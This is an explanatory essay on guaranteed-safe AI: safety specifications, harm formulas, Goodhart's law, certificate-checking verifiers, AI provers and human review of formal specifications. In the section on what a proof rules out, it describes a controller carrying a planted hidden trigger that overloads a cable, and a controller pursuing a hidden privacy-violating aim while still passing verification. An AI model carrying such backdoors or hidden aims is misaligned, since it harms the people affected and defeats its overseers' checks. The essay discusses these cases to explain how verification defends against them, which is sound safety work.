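In reinforcement learning, developers specify what they want with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that happens, and the AI learns to maximize the total. A safety specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the town's cable, this number could be the probability that the load stays within 100 MW all day, and a policy would pass if that probability were above 0.999999.

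The number has an upper limit because the AI should be able to satisfy the specification fully and then stop. If the charging controller earned a point for every megawatt of spare capacity, it would always have a reason to free up more, perhaps by cutting off homes. An upper limit isn't enough by itself, because a controller told to bring the chance of an overload as close to zero as possible would also never finish. The cut-off at one in a million lets it stop.

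Specifications can also express requirements that reward functions typically can't, because an ordinary reward function scores one course of events at a time and some requirements compare two. For example, a rule might require that two customers who differ only in name get the same charging. Another might require that nobody lose power who would have kept it without the AI, which compares what happens with what would have happened without the AI.

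### A formula for harm

Davidad's 2024 thesis gives an example of this last kind. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v: H(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬H(v, nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for all the conditions the AI does not decide, such as the weather or which machines break down, and is drawn from the probability distribution Ω. H(v, AI, ω) means that person *v* comes to harm if the AI acts under conditions ω. The symbols ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "and" and "not". The statement in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so its average, E, is the probability that it is true. The formula therefore requires a chance below one in 10,000 that anyone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

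Both halves of the formula use the same ω, so they compare the same day with and without the AI. Suppose an AI takes over ambulance dispatch, and "nothing" means that the human dispatchers carry on. A patient dies because of a late ambulance on 30 days in every 10,000 with human dispatchers, and on 10 with the AI. If those 10 patients would also have died with human dispatchers, the AI has harmed nobody and the probability is zero. If the AI saves all 30 patients but loses 10 others, the probability is 10 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. The formula would then forbid an AI that cuts deaths by two thirds, because it does not offset harm to some people with benefits to others.

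Engineers could not tell from hospital records which of these is true, since each day happens only once. The formula takes an average over the unknowns, so it needs a probability for each. The thesis handles worst cases separately, by requiring that the limit hold for every starting condition in a stated range. If the model uses a credal set, the average has a range of values, and the highest must be below the limit. Engineers who could not rule out either account of the ambulances would have to assume 10 in 10,000, and the AI would not meet the limit.

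### A short list instead of all human values

The formula does not define "harm". Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis proposes that keeping a fairly short, readable list of features near zero would be enough for safety. The list does not have to capture everything people value, so a future that satisfies it could still be unjust or dreary, and many good futures might violate it.

Davidad describes the goal as a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping enough resources for their previous standard of living. He compares it to law, where lawmakers have defined things that are definitely bad in increasingly formal terms and, in his view, greatly reduced them. The comparison is fair, but legislators can amend a law after people find a loophole, and judges can refuse an absurd reading. A verifier would accept a policy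 that exploited a loophole in the specification, and a powerful AI might leave no chance to correct it.

Suppose the list covers deaths, injuries, poverty and pollution. An AI could keep all four near zero while taking control of every government. Somebody who notices this can add a feature for political power, but the hypothesis requires such additions to end while people can still understand the list.

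The features must also be achievable. People already die every day, so total deaths cannot be near zero when the AI starts work. For an initial period, in which the AI would build infrastructure on a planetary scale, davidad would score only the difference its actions make compared with doing nothing. The harm formula uses the same comparison.

Davidad was optimistic largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries between agents. A boundary separates the inside of a living thing or a group from its surroundings and controls what passes between them, as a membrane does for a cell or a border for a country. The Markov blanket, a concept from statistics, can make this idea exact. It is a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. A specification could then limit any influence that gets around the boundary. For example, a bullet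 breaks through a person's boundary, but an offer the person hears and can refuse does not.

This idea is appealing because nobody has to list what each person values. However, lies and truth reach people through the same senses, and an AI could starve a city without touching anyone, so boundaries would need further rules about deception and access to necessities. ARIA's published plans for specifications also do not include boundaries. The example in the 2024 thesis uses a general notion of harm, and Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing but does not mention boundaries between agents.

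### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples here are for a robot that looks after an elderly person at home.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developers train the robot and sell it |
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges | Judges watch the robot and rate how safe it seems |
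| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can read | "Don't hurt anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The arm never moves faster than 20 cm a second near a person |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | The robot stops within a second if a network detects pain |
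| 5 | Many parts, all written by AI and audited by people | Hundreds of rules for stairs, cookers and medicines |
| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | A full definition of bodily injury |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The person's wish for privacy on Sundays is in there too |

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis implies that level 7 is unnecessary. The ranking does not account for how likely each kind of specification is to work, and a correct speed limit for the arm may protect people better than a full but flawed definition of injury. At level 4, a proof can be valid and the person can still get hurt if the network fails to recognise pain in someone who suffers quietly. Level 2 resembles the written principles that some AI companies use in training.

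### Hard cases

Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot's advice to show how hard specification can be. "Take more exercise" helps most people but could kill someone with a heart condition. A rule against harmful advice therefore needs a detailed model of the user's life and of what the user will do with the advice. They consider instead requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. This removes the need to model the user, but developers would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, and an AI that sincerely mistook harmful advice for safe advice would still satisfy the rule. "Harm" is also vague in some cases, and people would disagree about whether honest advice that ends a friendship has harmed anyone.

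Misinformation raises similar problems. Dickson, quoted by Ammann, does not expect chatbots "that come with proofs that they will never misinform". Developers could prove a narrower property, for example that every factual sentence matches an entry in an approved database. But a chatbot could still mislead people with true sentences, for instance by summarising ten drug trials and describing only the two that went well. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, so both cases show where it stops being useful.

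A drug with side effects is a better test of the harm formula, because the harm is easy to define. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 20,000 who would have lived without it, and 100,000 people take it. The chance that it kills at least one of them is over 99%, so the formula forbids the drug, even if it saves thousands of others. If the limit applied to each person separately, the drug would pass, because a risk of one in 20,000 is below the limit of one in 10,000. But neither version takes consent into account, and even the per-person version would reject a cancer drug that cures half its patients and kills one in a hundred, though many patients would gladly accept that risk.

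The formula is too lenient about harm by omission. Suppose an AI watches the heart monitors on a hospital ward, detects a failing heart and raises no alarm, and the patient dies. The patient would also have died if the AI had done nothing, so by the formula the AI has harmed nobody. The engineers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened under the nurse who used to watch the monitors, or add a separate requirement that the AI report nearly all emergencies.

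An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives another definition of harm, which can cover omissions. It assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose death has a utility of 0, survival after an alarm has 0.8, and the default for a patient on a monitored ward is 0.9. If the AI stays silent and the patient dies, its silence causes harm. On a remote mountain the default might be 0, and the same silence would not count as harm. The definition matches common sense in both cases only because someone chose sensible defaults. The paper calls it a starting point and concedes that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

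Specifying the behaviour of a whole system can be easier than specifying each part. Engineers can formally define a collision, for example, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook with ranked rules, so that avoiding a collision can take priority over staying in lane. The backup system would follow a shorter set of core rules in unfamiliar conditions. They also mention devices that need only simple specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or an AI chip that works only in one place and for a limited time.

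### Goodhart's law

When people cannot define what they care about, they often measure something related. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In most care homes, fewer falls mean better care, but an AI required to keep falls below a strict limit could do so by never letting the residents out of bed.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the law applies to specifications, and that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI is a strong planner. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what to aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is largely true, but showing that rival methods share the problem does not protect the residents. A proof could make matters worse if people took it as evidence of good care.

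Their other reply is that better AI will make specifications easier to write. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. If one candidate limits falls and another also requires a daily walk, an AI can produce a plan that keeps everyone in bed, which passes the first and fails the second. People would see at once what the first is missing. This method is practical, but it depends on somebody having thought of the walk, or on an AI critic that doesn't overlook the same things as the author.

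A fixed limit should reduce the pressure that makes Goodhart's law so damaging, but only if the AI's other goals have limits too. Suppose training can produce 1,010 policies that meet the limit on falls, a thousand through good care and ten by confining people to bed. If training returns a policy at random, the chance of a bad one is about 1%, but if it returns the cheapest and confinement is cheapest, the chance is 100%. Ammann suggests treating the task as a reach-avoid problem, in which the AI must reach a stated goal while staying out of forbidden states. This gives the task an endpoint as well, though customers who pay for the care will still want it cheaper.

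Developers could also try to learn a specification from people's choices instead of writing one. But different preferences can produce the same behaviour, and even unlimited data may not separate them. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts. Learned specifications are also usually unreadable, which removes the main advantage Ammann claims for the approach, that many people can inspect an explicit specification and object to it.

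### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect definition of harm, someone would still have to choose the maximum acceptable probability of it. The limit of one in 10,000 is only an example, and it applies to one system. If a thousand independent systems each had a risk just under the limit, the chance that at least one of them would harm somebody would be about 9.5%. A single limit also treats one death and a thousand deaths alike. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an established alternative, the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

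The bargaining solver in davidad's 2022 design has to meet only a weak condition: it must rule out policies that could be improved for one party without making any other party worse off. If two towns are dividing £100 million, every division that hands out all the money meets this condition, including one that gives everything to the first town. The design lets the solver choose at random among policies, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. The final vote on deployment could be weighted or follow some other rule that a weighted majority prefers.

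Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, show how chance can help when each party has a minimum standard. In their example, three parties score three options between 0 and 1:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Average under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Party B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
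| Party C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No option is acceptable to every party. But a lottery that picks option 1 with 25% probability, option 2 with 60% and option 3 with 15% meets everyone's minimum on average. The method asks the parties only yes-or-no questions, and either finds such a lottery or proves that none exists. For example, no lottery can satisfy two parties who each insist on a different option at least 60% of the time, so someone has to come up with a new option.

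This works well for decisions that come up many times a day, such as which of two AI models should answer a request. It is less suitable for a single irreversible deployment, because Party C accepts the lottery for its average outcome but has a 60% chance of getting option 2, which C would have rejected.

In his 2024 thesis, davidad assigned these questions to a planned "sociotechnical gate", in which diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy each system. He explained that the programme needed this gate because a method that makes AI obey any specification will also work for one that most of the people affected had no part in writing. ARIA has since funded six teams to connect the technology to society, including teams working on deliberation, AI that follows the law and, under Markus Brill, ways to combine people's safety preferences.

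In a first result from Brill's project, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to, given how each person ranks the options and which ones they find acceptable. Society can consent to all of the options, some or none. It should reject an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a decisively better one is available.

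The rule they favour for combining the first two principles gives minorities a limited veto. A group can block an option if everyone in the group finds it unacceptable and

*s* / *a* > 1 − *b*

where *s* is the size of the group, *a* is the number of people who accept the option, and *b* is the share of all the options that everyone in the group prefers to it. Suppose 100 residents are considering ten plans for their electricity grid, and 60 of them accept a certain plan. Fifteen of the others reject it and all prefer the same eight plans. Since 15/60 is 0.25 and 1 − 0.8 is 0.2, they can block it. If 80 residents had accepted the plan, the same 15 could not, because 15/80 is only about 0.19. Any plan that a majority rejects always fails.

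The researchers tested several rules on five datasets. One dataset covered 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, simple majority approval allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. In 52, the proportional veto allowed an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. The combined rule had neither problem in any of the five datasets, but it needs an extra filter to remove options when a decisively better one exists.

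Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views honestly, and leave open whether someone could gain by exaggerating. The data also covered political candidates, kidney patients and the choices of self-driving cars, but none of it recorded people's views on a formal specification or a limit such as one in 10,000. Judging a probability that small is a different task from ranking four answers. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists as an open question how to make choices about acceptable risk legitimate for the people they affect, especially when little is known about those people's attitudes to risk.

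## Certificates and the verifier: letting an untrusted AI search for the proof

A world model and a safety specification turn the question of whether an AI is safe into a mathematical one. For a neural network that controls a power grid, answering it may take far more reasoning than a team of engineers could do by hand. Davidad's approach has a powerful AI do that reasoning and a small program check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI.

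### Hard to find, easy to check

A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and if it is valid, the specification holds. Similarly, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 work, no matter who found them. An AI can search for a certificate by any method, including guesswork, because a false certificate fails the check.

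Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. People then have to understand those lines, but not the proof or the AI it concerns. The verifier can therefore be very large and sophisticated, as long as its last step is simple.

Davidad's model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that this can work for capable AI controllers. In his 2022 draft, the AI only supplies guesses that speed up the search, and he thinks such guesses would be a poor way for AIs to coordinate with one another or gain power.

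A proof that passes the checker can still mislead people. Suppose the engineers assume in one part of a model that demand never falls below 60 MW, and in another that it never exceeds 50 MW. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that the controller is safe, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. The checker might also contain a bug that a powerful search could find by chance, which is a good reason to keep the checker short.

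### A certificate worked in full

Suppose a chemical plant has a risk level from 0 to 10. At level 0 it shuts down safely and permanently, and at level 10 it explodes. Each hour at any level in between, the risk rises one level with probability 1/3 or falls one level with probability 2/3. The plant is now at level 3, and its managers want to know the chance that it will ever explode.

An AI proposes this function as a certificate:

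V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

V is 1 at level 10 and halves with each level below that, reaching 1/1,024 at level 0. The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 at the explosion, and that it never rises on average from one hour to the next. A step up doubles V and a step down halves it, so the average after one step is

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V

V therefore stays constant on average, and at level 0 it doesn't change at all. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

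At level 3, V is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. Its average never rises from one step to the next, so it stays at or below 1/128. Let *p* be the chance that the plant has exploded by some later time. Explosions contribute *p* × 1 to the average, and the other outcomes cannot contribute less than zero. So *p* is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%, however long the plant runs.

The exact chance is slightly lower. The plant ends up at level 0 or level 10, so the final average of V is *p* + (1 − *p*)/1,024. Setting this equal to 1/128 gives *p* = 7/1,023, or about 0.7%. The certificate is sound, but its bound is slightly high because it leaves out the small value that V still has after a safe shutdown.

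If the AI had proposed 3^(x − 10) instead, it would have claimed a risk of only 1/2,187, or 0.05%. But a step up would triple V and a step down would divide it by three, giving an average of about 1.22V, so the checker would reject the certificate whether the AI had made a mistake or was trying to make the plant look safer. Testing is a much weaker safeguard here, since 100 simulated runs of the plant have about an even chance of showing no explosion.

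The certificate also holds if the engineers know only that the upward probability is at most 1/3. V falls on average when the probability is below 1/3, so the limit of 1/128 applies to the whole credal set, even if the probability changes every hour.

If the upward probability may be as high as 0.4, the average after one step can reach 0.4 × 2V + 0.6 × V/2 = 1.1V, and the certificate fails. The AI then has to search for another certificate and might find 1.5^(x − 10), which passes because 0.4 × 1.5V + 0.6 × V/1.5 = V. From level 3, this certificate guarantees only that the risk is at most 1.5⁻⁷, or about 5.9%.

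The guarantee is now more than seven times weaker, but most of that reflects a real increase in danger. If the upward probability is 0.4, the exact chance of an explosion is 4.2%. If it might be 0.5, the best certificate is x/10, which gives an upper bound of 30%. Better measurements or a safer plant could lower that bound, but a better prover can't.

### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how strong an assurance each would give, as they do with world models and specifications. The examples here are for the town's charging controller, which must not overload a 100 MW cable.

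| Level | Verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The company takes the supplier's word |
| 1 | Improvised tests | Engineers simulate a few cold evenings |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every supplier's controller faces the same 500 evenings |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template | A program varies the weather and the number of cars |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | The program alters the evenings that came closest to an overload |
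| 5 | Attacks that also use the system's internal states | The program looks inside the controller's network for unusual behaviour to trigger |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever | The program estimates the chance of an overload, and the estimate improves with time |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | The sampling starts where an overload seems most likely |
| 8 | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered | Engineers can stop the program and know what it has missed |
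| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof that the daily chance of an overload is below one in a million |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof that people can read and check | An engineer works through the proof in an afternoon |

The paper recommends level 8 or above for strong guarantees. It treats level 9 as enough for formal proofs, since people can rely on the small checker instead of reading the proof. Davidad's 2024 thesis also allows level 7. After consulting other experts, he widened the programme to include estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided the method also searches for the worst cases.

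The difference between levels 7 and 8 matters when someone has to stop the computer and decide. Suppose a controller has 40 on-off inputs, which gives about 1.1 trillion combinations. A program that tests a million of them a second would finish in about 13 days. If it has found no failure after a week, engineers using a level 8 method know that 45% of the combinations remain, while engineers using a level 7 method know only that the program would eventually reach the rest. With 60 inputs, testing every combination would take more than 36,000 years.

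Level 7 may still be the best option for systems too complicated for any proof, and a search that starts with the most likely failures will often find them early. The thesis suggests a kind of certificate for these estimates too. The AI would give the checker a full record of its calculation, and the checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source, so that the AI couldn't repeat the sampling until it got a favorable estimate.

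### Splitting the problem into cases

The plant's certificate was a one-line formula, but few neural networks can be described so simply. Branch-and-bound can prove that a quantity stays below a limit over a whole range of conditions. A program calculates a rough upper bound for the range and, if the bound is above the limit, splits the range and repeats the calculation on each part.

Suppose a charging rule adds 40x(1 − x) MW to the load, where x is the share of the town's cars that are plugged in, and the engineers want to prove that the added load stays below 12 MW. For a rough bound, the program multiplies 40 by the largest possible x and the largest possible 1 − x. For the full range from 0 to 1 this gives 40 MW, which is too high to prove the limit. For x between 0 and 0.25 it gives 40 × 0.25 × 1 = 10 MW, so the program doesn't need to split that part further. It keeps splitting the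 parts nearer the middle, and with eight pieces every bound is at most 11.25 MW, compared with a true maximum of 10 MW.

The list of eight pieces is the certificate. The checker confirms that the pieces cover everything from 0 to 1 and that each bound is below 12 MW. An AI can speed up the search by guessing where to split. A bad guess leads to more pieces, but the bound on each piece is still true.

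The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of quantities. Splitting the range of each of 50 quantities in two produces about a quadrillion pieces. Good bounds make most of this work unnecessary, and branch-and-bound tools such as α,β-CROWN have proved properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. However, they usually prove that no tiny change to one particular picture will alter its label. That involves a single pass through the network, whereas a grid controller acts thousands of times and its actions affect the conditions it faces next.

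### Neural certificates

A neural certificate is a neural network that serves as V. Developers train it on examples, and then a program checks that it obeys the rules in every case, including those it wasn't trained on. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to electronic circuit designs.

One example is a buffer, a temporary store for data. A counter climbs from 0 to 7 as the buffer fills and falls back to 0 as it empties, and the specification requires the buffer to become full again and again, forever. The certificate gives each state a number. The number is 8 when the buffer is empty and falls by one at each tick of the clock, reaching 1 when the buffer is full. It then jumps to 14 and falls again. Since the number falls at every tick until the buffer is full, and cannot fall forever, the buffer must fill up again.

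The researchers trained small networks to produce such numbers from random runs of a circuit. A solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, then searched all the circuit's possible steps for one that broke the rule. If it found one, the researchers added that step to the training data and tried again.

This method proved 180 of 194 tasks, with a five-hour limit for each. The leading commercial tool proved 156, and the better of two academic tools proved 117. The networks had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. They failed on all ten tasks for a video display controller because training got stuck.

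These results support the feasibility hypothesis, but checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, and the solver is a large program that might have bugs. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes supporting certificates from solvers, among other kinds, which would let a simpler program check the solver's answer. Circuits are also a favourable case, because the design file is already an exact model of the circuit's logic. The test designs were common building blocks, such as counters and display controllers, and the specifications required useful events to keep happening but did not limit the probability of harm.

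Physical systems need certificates that can handle chance and continuous movement. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* and tested it on three control tasks. The supermartingale resembles the plant's V, but it must fall by a minimum amount on average until the system reaches its target. It therefore limits the chance that the system enters an unsafe state or never reaches its target.

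In a follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained controllers to steer a point through nine rooms on a flat map, from one corner to the opposite one. The point had to avoid the walls while random disturbances pushed it at every step. A controller trained for the whole journey sometimes steered the point into a wall, and the researchers could not find a certificate for it.

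They then divided the journey into shorter trips between rooms. The certificates guaranteed success on individual trips with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. These guarantees multiply, so the guarantee for the best complete route was only 33.0%. The point never touched a wall in the runs the researchers plotted, so the controllers were probably much safer than the researchers could prove. But a company whose specification allows one failure in a million would still need a much stronger guarantee.

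The same paper showed how to get a stronger guarantee from a certificate. If V is 100 times higher at the disaster than at the start, the older formula guarantees 99% safety. Žikelić and colleagues also took into account that V shrinks at every step and that a disaster takes many steps to reach. In one example, this raised the guarantee to 99.87% with the same certificate. But the point's position takes only two numbers to describe, while a model of a town with 4,000 cars would need thousands.

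### Joining small certificates together

Large systems might be easier to verify in parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions about the parts around it. Suppose the town's charging controller keeps the load below 100 MW if its meter is accurate to within 1 MW, and the meter is that accurate if its temperature stays below 50 degrees. The meter's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, so the load stays below 100 MW whenever the meter's temperature stays below 50 degrees, and nobody has to analyse the controller and the meter together to show this.

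*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for joining certificates in this way. (A Lyapunov function is a function related to V that engineers use to show that a system settles down.) The rules cover simple machines, systems with random behaviour and systems that change continuously, so a certificate for software could in principle be joined to one for a motor. A second rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, if the simplified model faithfully follows the detailed one's behaviour.

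ARIA funded both researchers. Their paper is pure theory and leaves practical software to later work. Applying the theory still requires finding suitable assumptions. If the controller needed a meter accurate to 0.1 MW, the two certificates could not be combined, even though each was valid.

### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of code correct. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including about 9 for tools and methods that others could reuse.

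In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, teams put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles and invited experts to attack them. According to Ammann's thesis, the components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann also acknowledges that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size.

AI has made this problem more pressing by making code much faster to produce. The thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, proving 16,000 lines correct would take about 37 person-years, or about 20 if the tools already existed. The comparison is rough because a biology program is not a kernel, but it shows why verification by hand can't keep up with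 AI-written code.

### AI provers in 2025 and 2026

AI has become much better at formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, proved 88.9% of a standard set of competition problems, but only 49 of 658 from the harder Putnam competition for undergraduates. By late 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs in research mathematics.

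Progress on software is harder to measure. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could turn formal specifications into programs with proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language used mainly for mathematics. These tasks were far smaller than an operating system. Ammann's thesis, from May 2026, still describes moving from toy examples to complete, maintained programs as a goal.

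A mathematical theorem stays the same once somebody has proved it, but developers change their programs every week, and each change can break the proof that a program is correct. An AI that could repair proofs as quickly as it edits code would remove much of the work that made seL4 exceptional.

### Would the help come too late?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson forecast that AI would not greatly help this approach until superintelligence arrived, if then, which would be too late. Dickson accepted that AI was likely to help with proofs, but doubted it would do the same for modelling and specification, on which experts had already spent millions of hours. Dickson argued that even many AIs as capable as human experts might not change much.

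This forecast looks too pessimistic for software and circuits, because the code or design supplies most of the model. The main obstacle is therefore the work of proving, which AI can do. Dickson also favoured more verification of code, so the disagreement is partly about how much it would achieve.

The forecast may still be right about the physical world. AI can write exact models of some simple simulated environments but fails on others, and reasoning alone cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made. More AI experts would help a grid company write down what its engineers know about demand, but they would help much less with an illness that nobody understands.

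Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building an AI to help with proofs before AI became dangerous. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science. One model would translate published mathematics into formal statements, another would try to prove them, and both would learn from the successes. Such an AI would know little about the outside world and so would have little opportunity to seek power.

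The idea resembles Drexler's narrow specialists of 2015 and has the same practical weakness. Developers have found it convenient to adapt general models, as davidad's 2024 thesis proposed, and those models contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. Because the prover then has this knowledge, the arrangement's safety depends on the checker and on limiting what else the prover can do.

### What a proof rules out

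Training can give a system aims that differ from the ones its developers tried to instil, a problem known as inner misalignment. davidad responds that a proof can rule out behaviour that violates the specification, whatever its cause.

Suppose training has left the charging controller with a hidden rule. If the load is exactly 87.316 MW at 3:12 a.m., the controller charges all 4,000 cars at full power, which adds 28 MW and overloads the cable. Tests would almost certainly miss this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker could plant such a trigger and make finding it as hard as breaking a code.

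The world model gives demand a range, without a probability for each value, so the specification has to hold at every value in that range, including 87.316 MW. The hidden rule makes the controller violate the specification there, so no valid proof exists, and the controller stays off without the verifier having to find the trigger. Davidad adds that a model checker works with the entire network, whereas people who study a network's inner workings can follow only the parts they understand.

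Some safe systems will stay off too, because the search can fail to find a certificate for a safe design. Giacobbe and colleagues' method failed on ten display tasks, but the commercial tool proved all ten, so nothing was wrong with those designs.

A proof also cannot rule out harm that nobody has specified. The charging controller's specification limits the load on the cable and requires the cars to be ready by seven. A controller could meet both requirements while timing the charging so that burglars could work out from the load which houses were empty. A controller with a hidden aim of this kind could pursue it and still have a valid certificate. The engineers could add a privacy rule, but they would not learn from the proof that one was missing.

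## What people must judge: plans, specifications, debates or written principles

A person has to notice that the charging controller's specification lacks a privacy rule. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof can help with verification, but validation depends on human judgement. Approaches to AI safety differ in what people must judge.

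### Five kinds of review

In Drexler's open agency, a project's managers read a few competing plans written in ordinary language, along with comments from AI critics. They choose one plan, then read the monitors' reports at each stage before approving the next.

In davidad's design, people audit a world model and a safety specification. They don't have to understand the policy or the proof.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program and the other looks for faults. They argue about one function, then about one step in that function, and finally about which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up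 without understanding the rest of the change. Developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, so the first AI should learn to write code that survives criticism.

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in the same year. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. To check whether a drug plan is safe, the person might ask one copy whether the molecule resembles any known liver poison and another whether the doses are unusually high. Developers then train a new assistant to answer as the person and the copies did together, and repeat the process with the new assistant.

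Developers write a constitution, a set of principles in ordinary language, and train a model to follow it. The model must then interpret the principles in each conversation.

| Approach | What the reader judges | Who reads | How often | If the reader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's open agency | A few plans, with AI criticism | The project's managers | At every stage | The project may lose a stage, or do lasting harm if the step is irreversible |
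| Davidad's design | A world model and a specification | Experts, and representatives of the people affected | Before deployment and after every revision | A valid proof covers a harmful system until a monitor or a person notices |
| Debate | The last disputed point in an argument | Human judges, or a weaker AI | Many times during training | Training rewards a false answer |
| Iterated amplification | Small sub-questions and their answers | A person working with AI assistants | Many times during training | The error spreads to larger answers and to the next assistant |
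| Constitution | Principles in ordinary language | People, who write them, and the model, which interprets them | People at each revision, the model whenever it applies them | The model may behave badly in any situation the principles were meant to cover |

A debate judge who occasionally picks the wrong side at random mostly adds noise to training, but a missing rule in a specification affects everything the AI does under it. However, experts can spend months on a specification and publish it for others to criticise, which nobody could do for every debate in a training run. Davidad's approach therefore depends on how well careful readers can judge formal text.

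### Reading formal text

In the comments below his 2022 post, davidad raised the main objection himself. People are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so why not rely directly on the informal judgement they already use for plans? He replied that informal judgement is also faulty, because people disagree with one another and judge equivalent situations differently. He gave three reasons for hope about formal text:

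- The best formal descriptions may turn out to be surprisingly short.
- Code review works. By his account, at least three people have reviewed every one of the several billion lines of Google's code, and the code is highly reliable.
- AI assistants can help, although he warned that their explanations are often untruthful and can't replace understanding the text.

Experiments with unaided readers are discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used a formal logic to restrict where players could go and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed a specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time. "Every plan would win" was the correct answer for half of the specifications, so someone who always chose it would have scored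 about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval, and were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. The length of the formulas made no significant difference either, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

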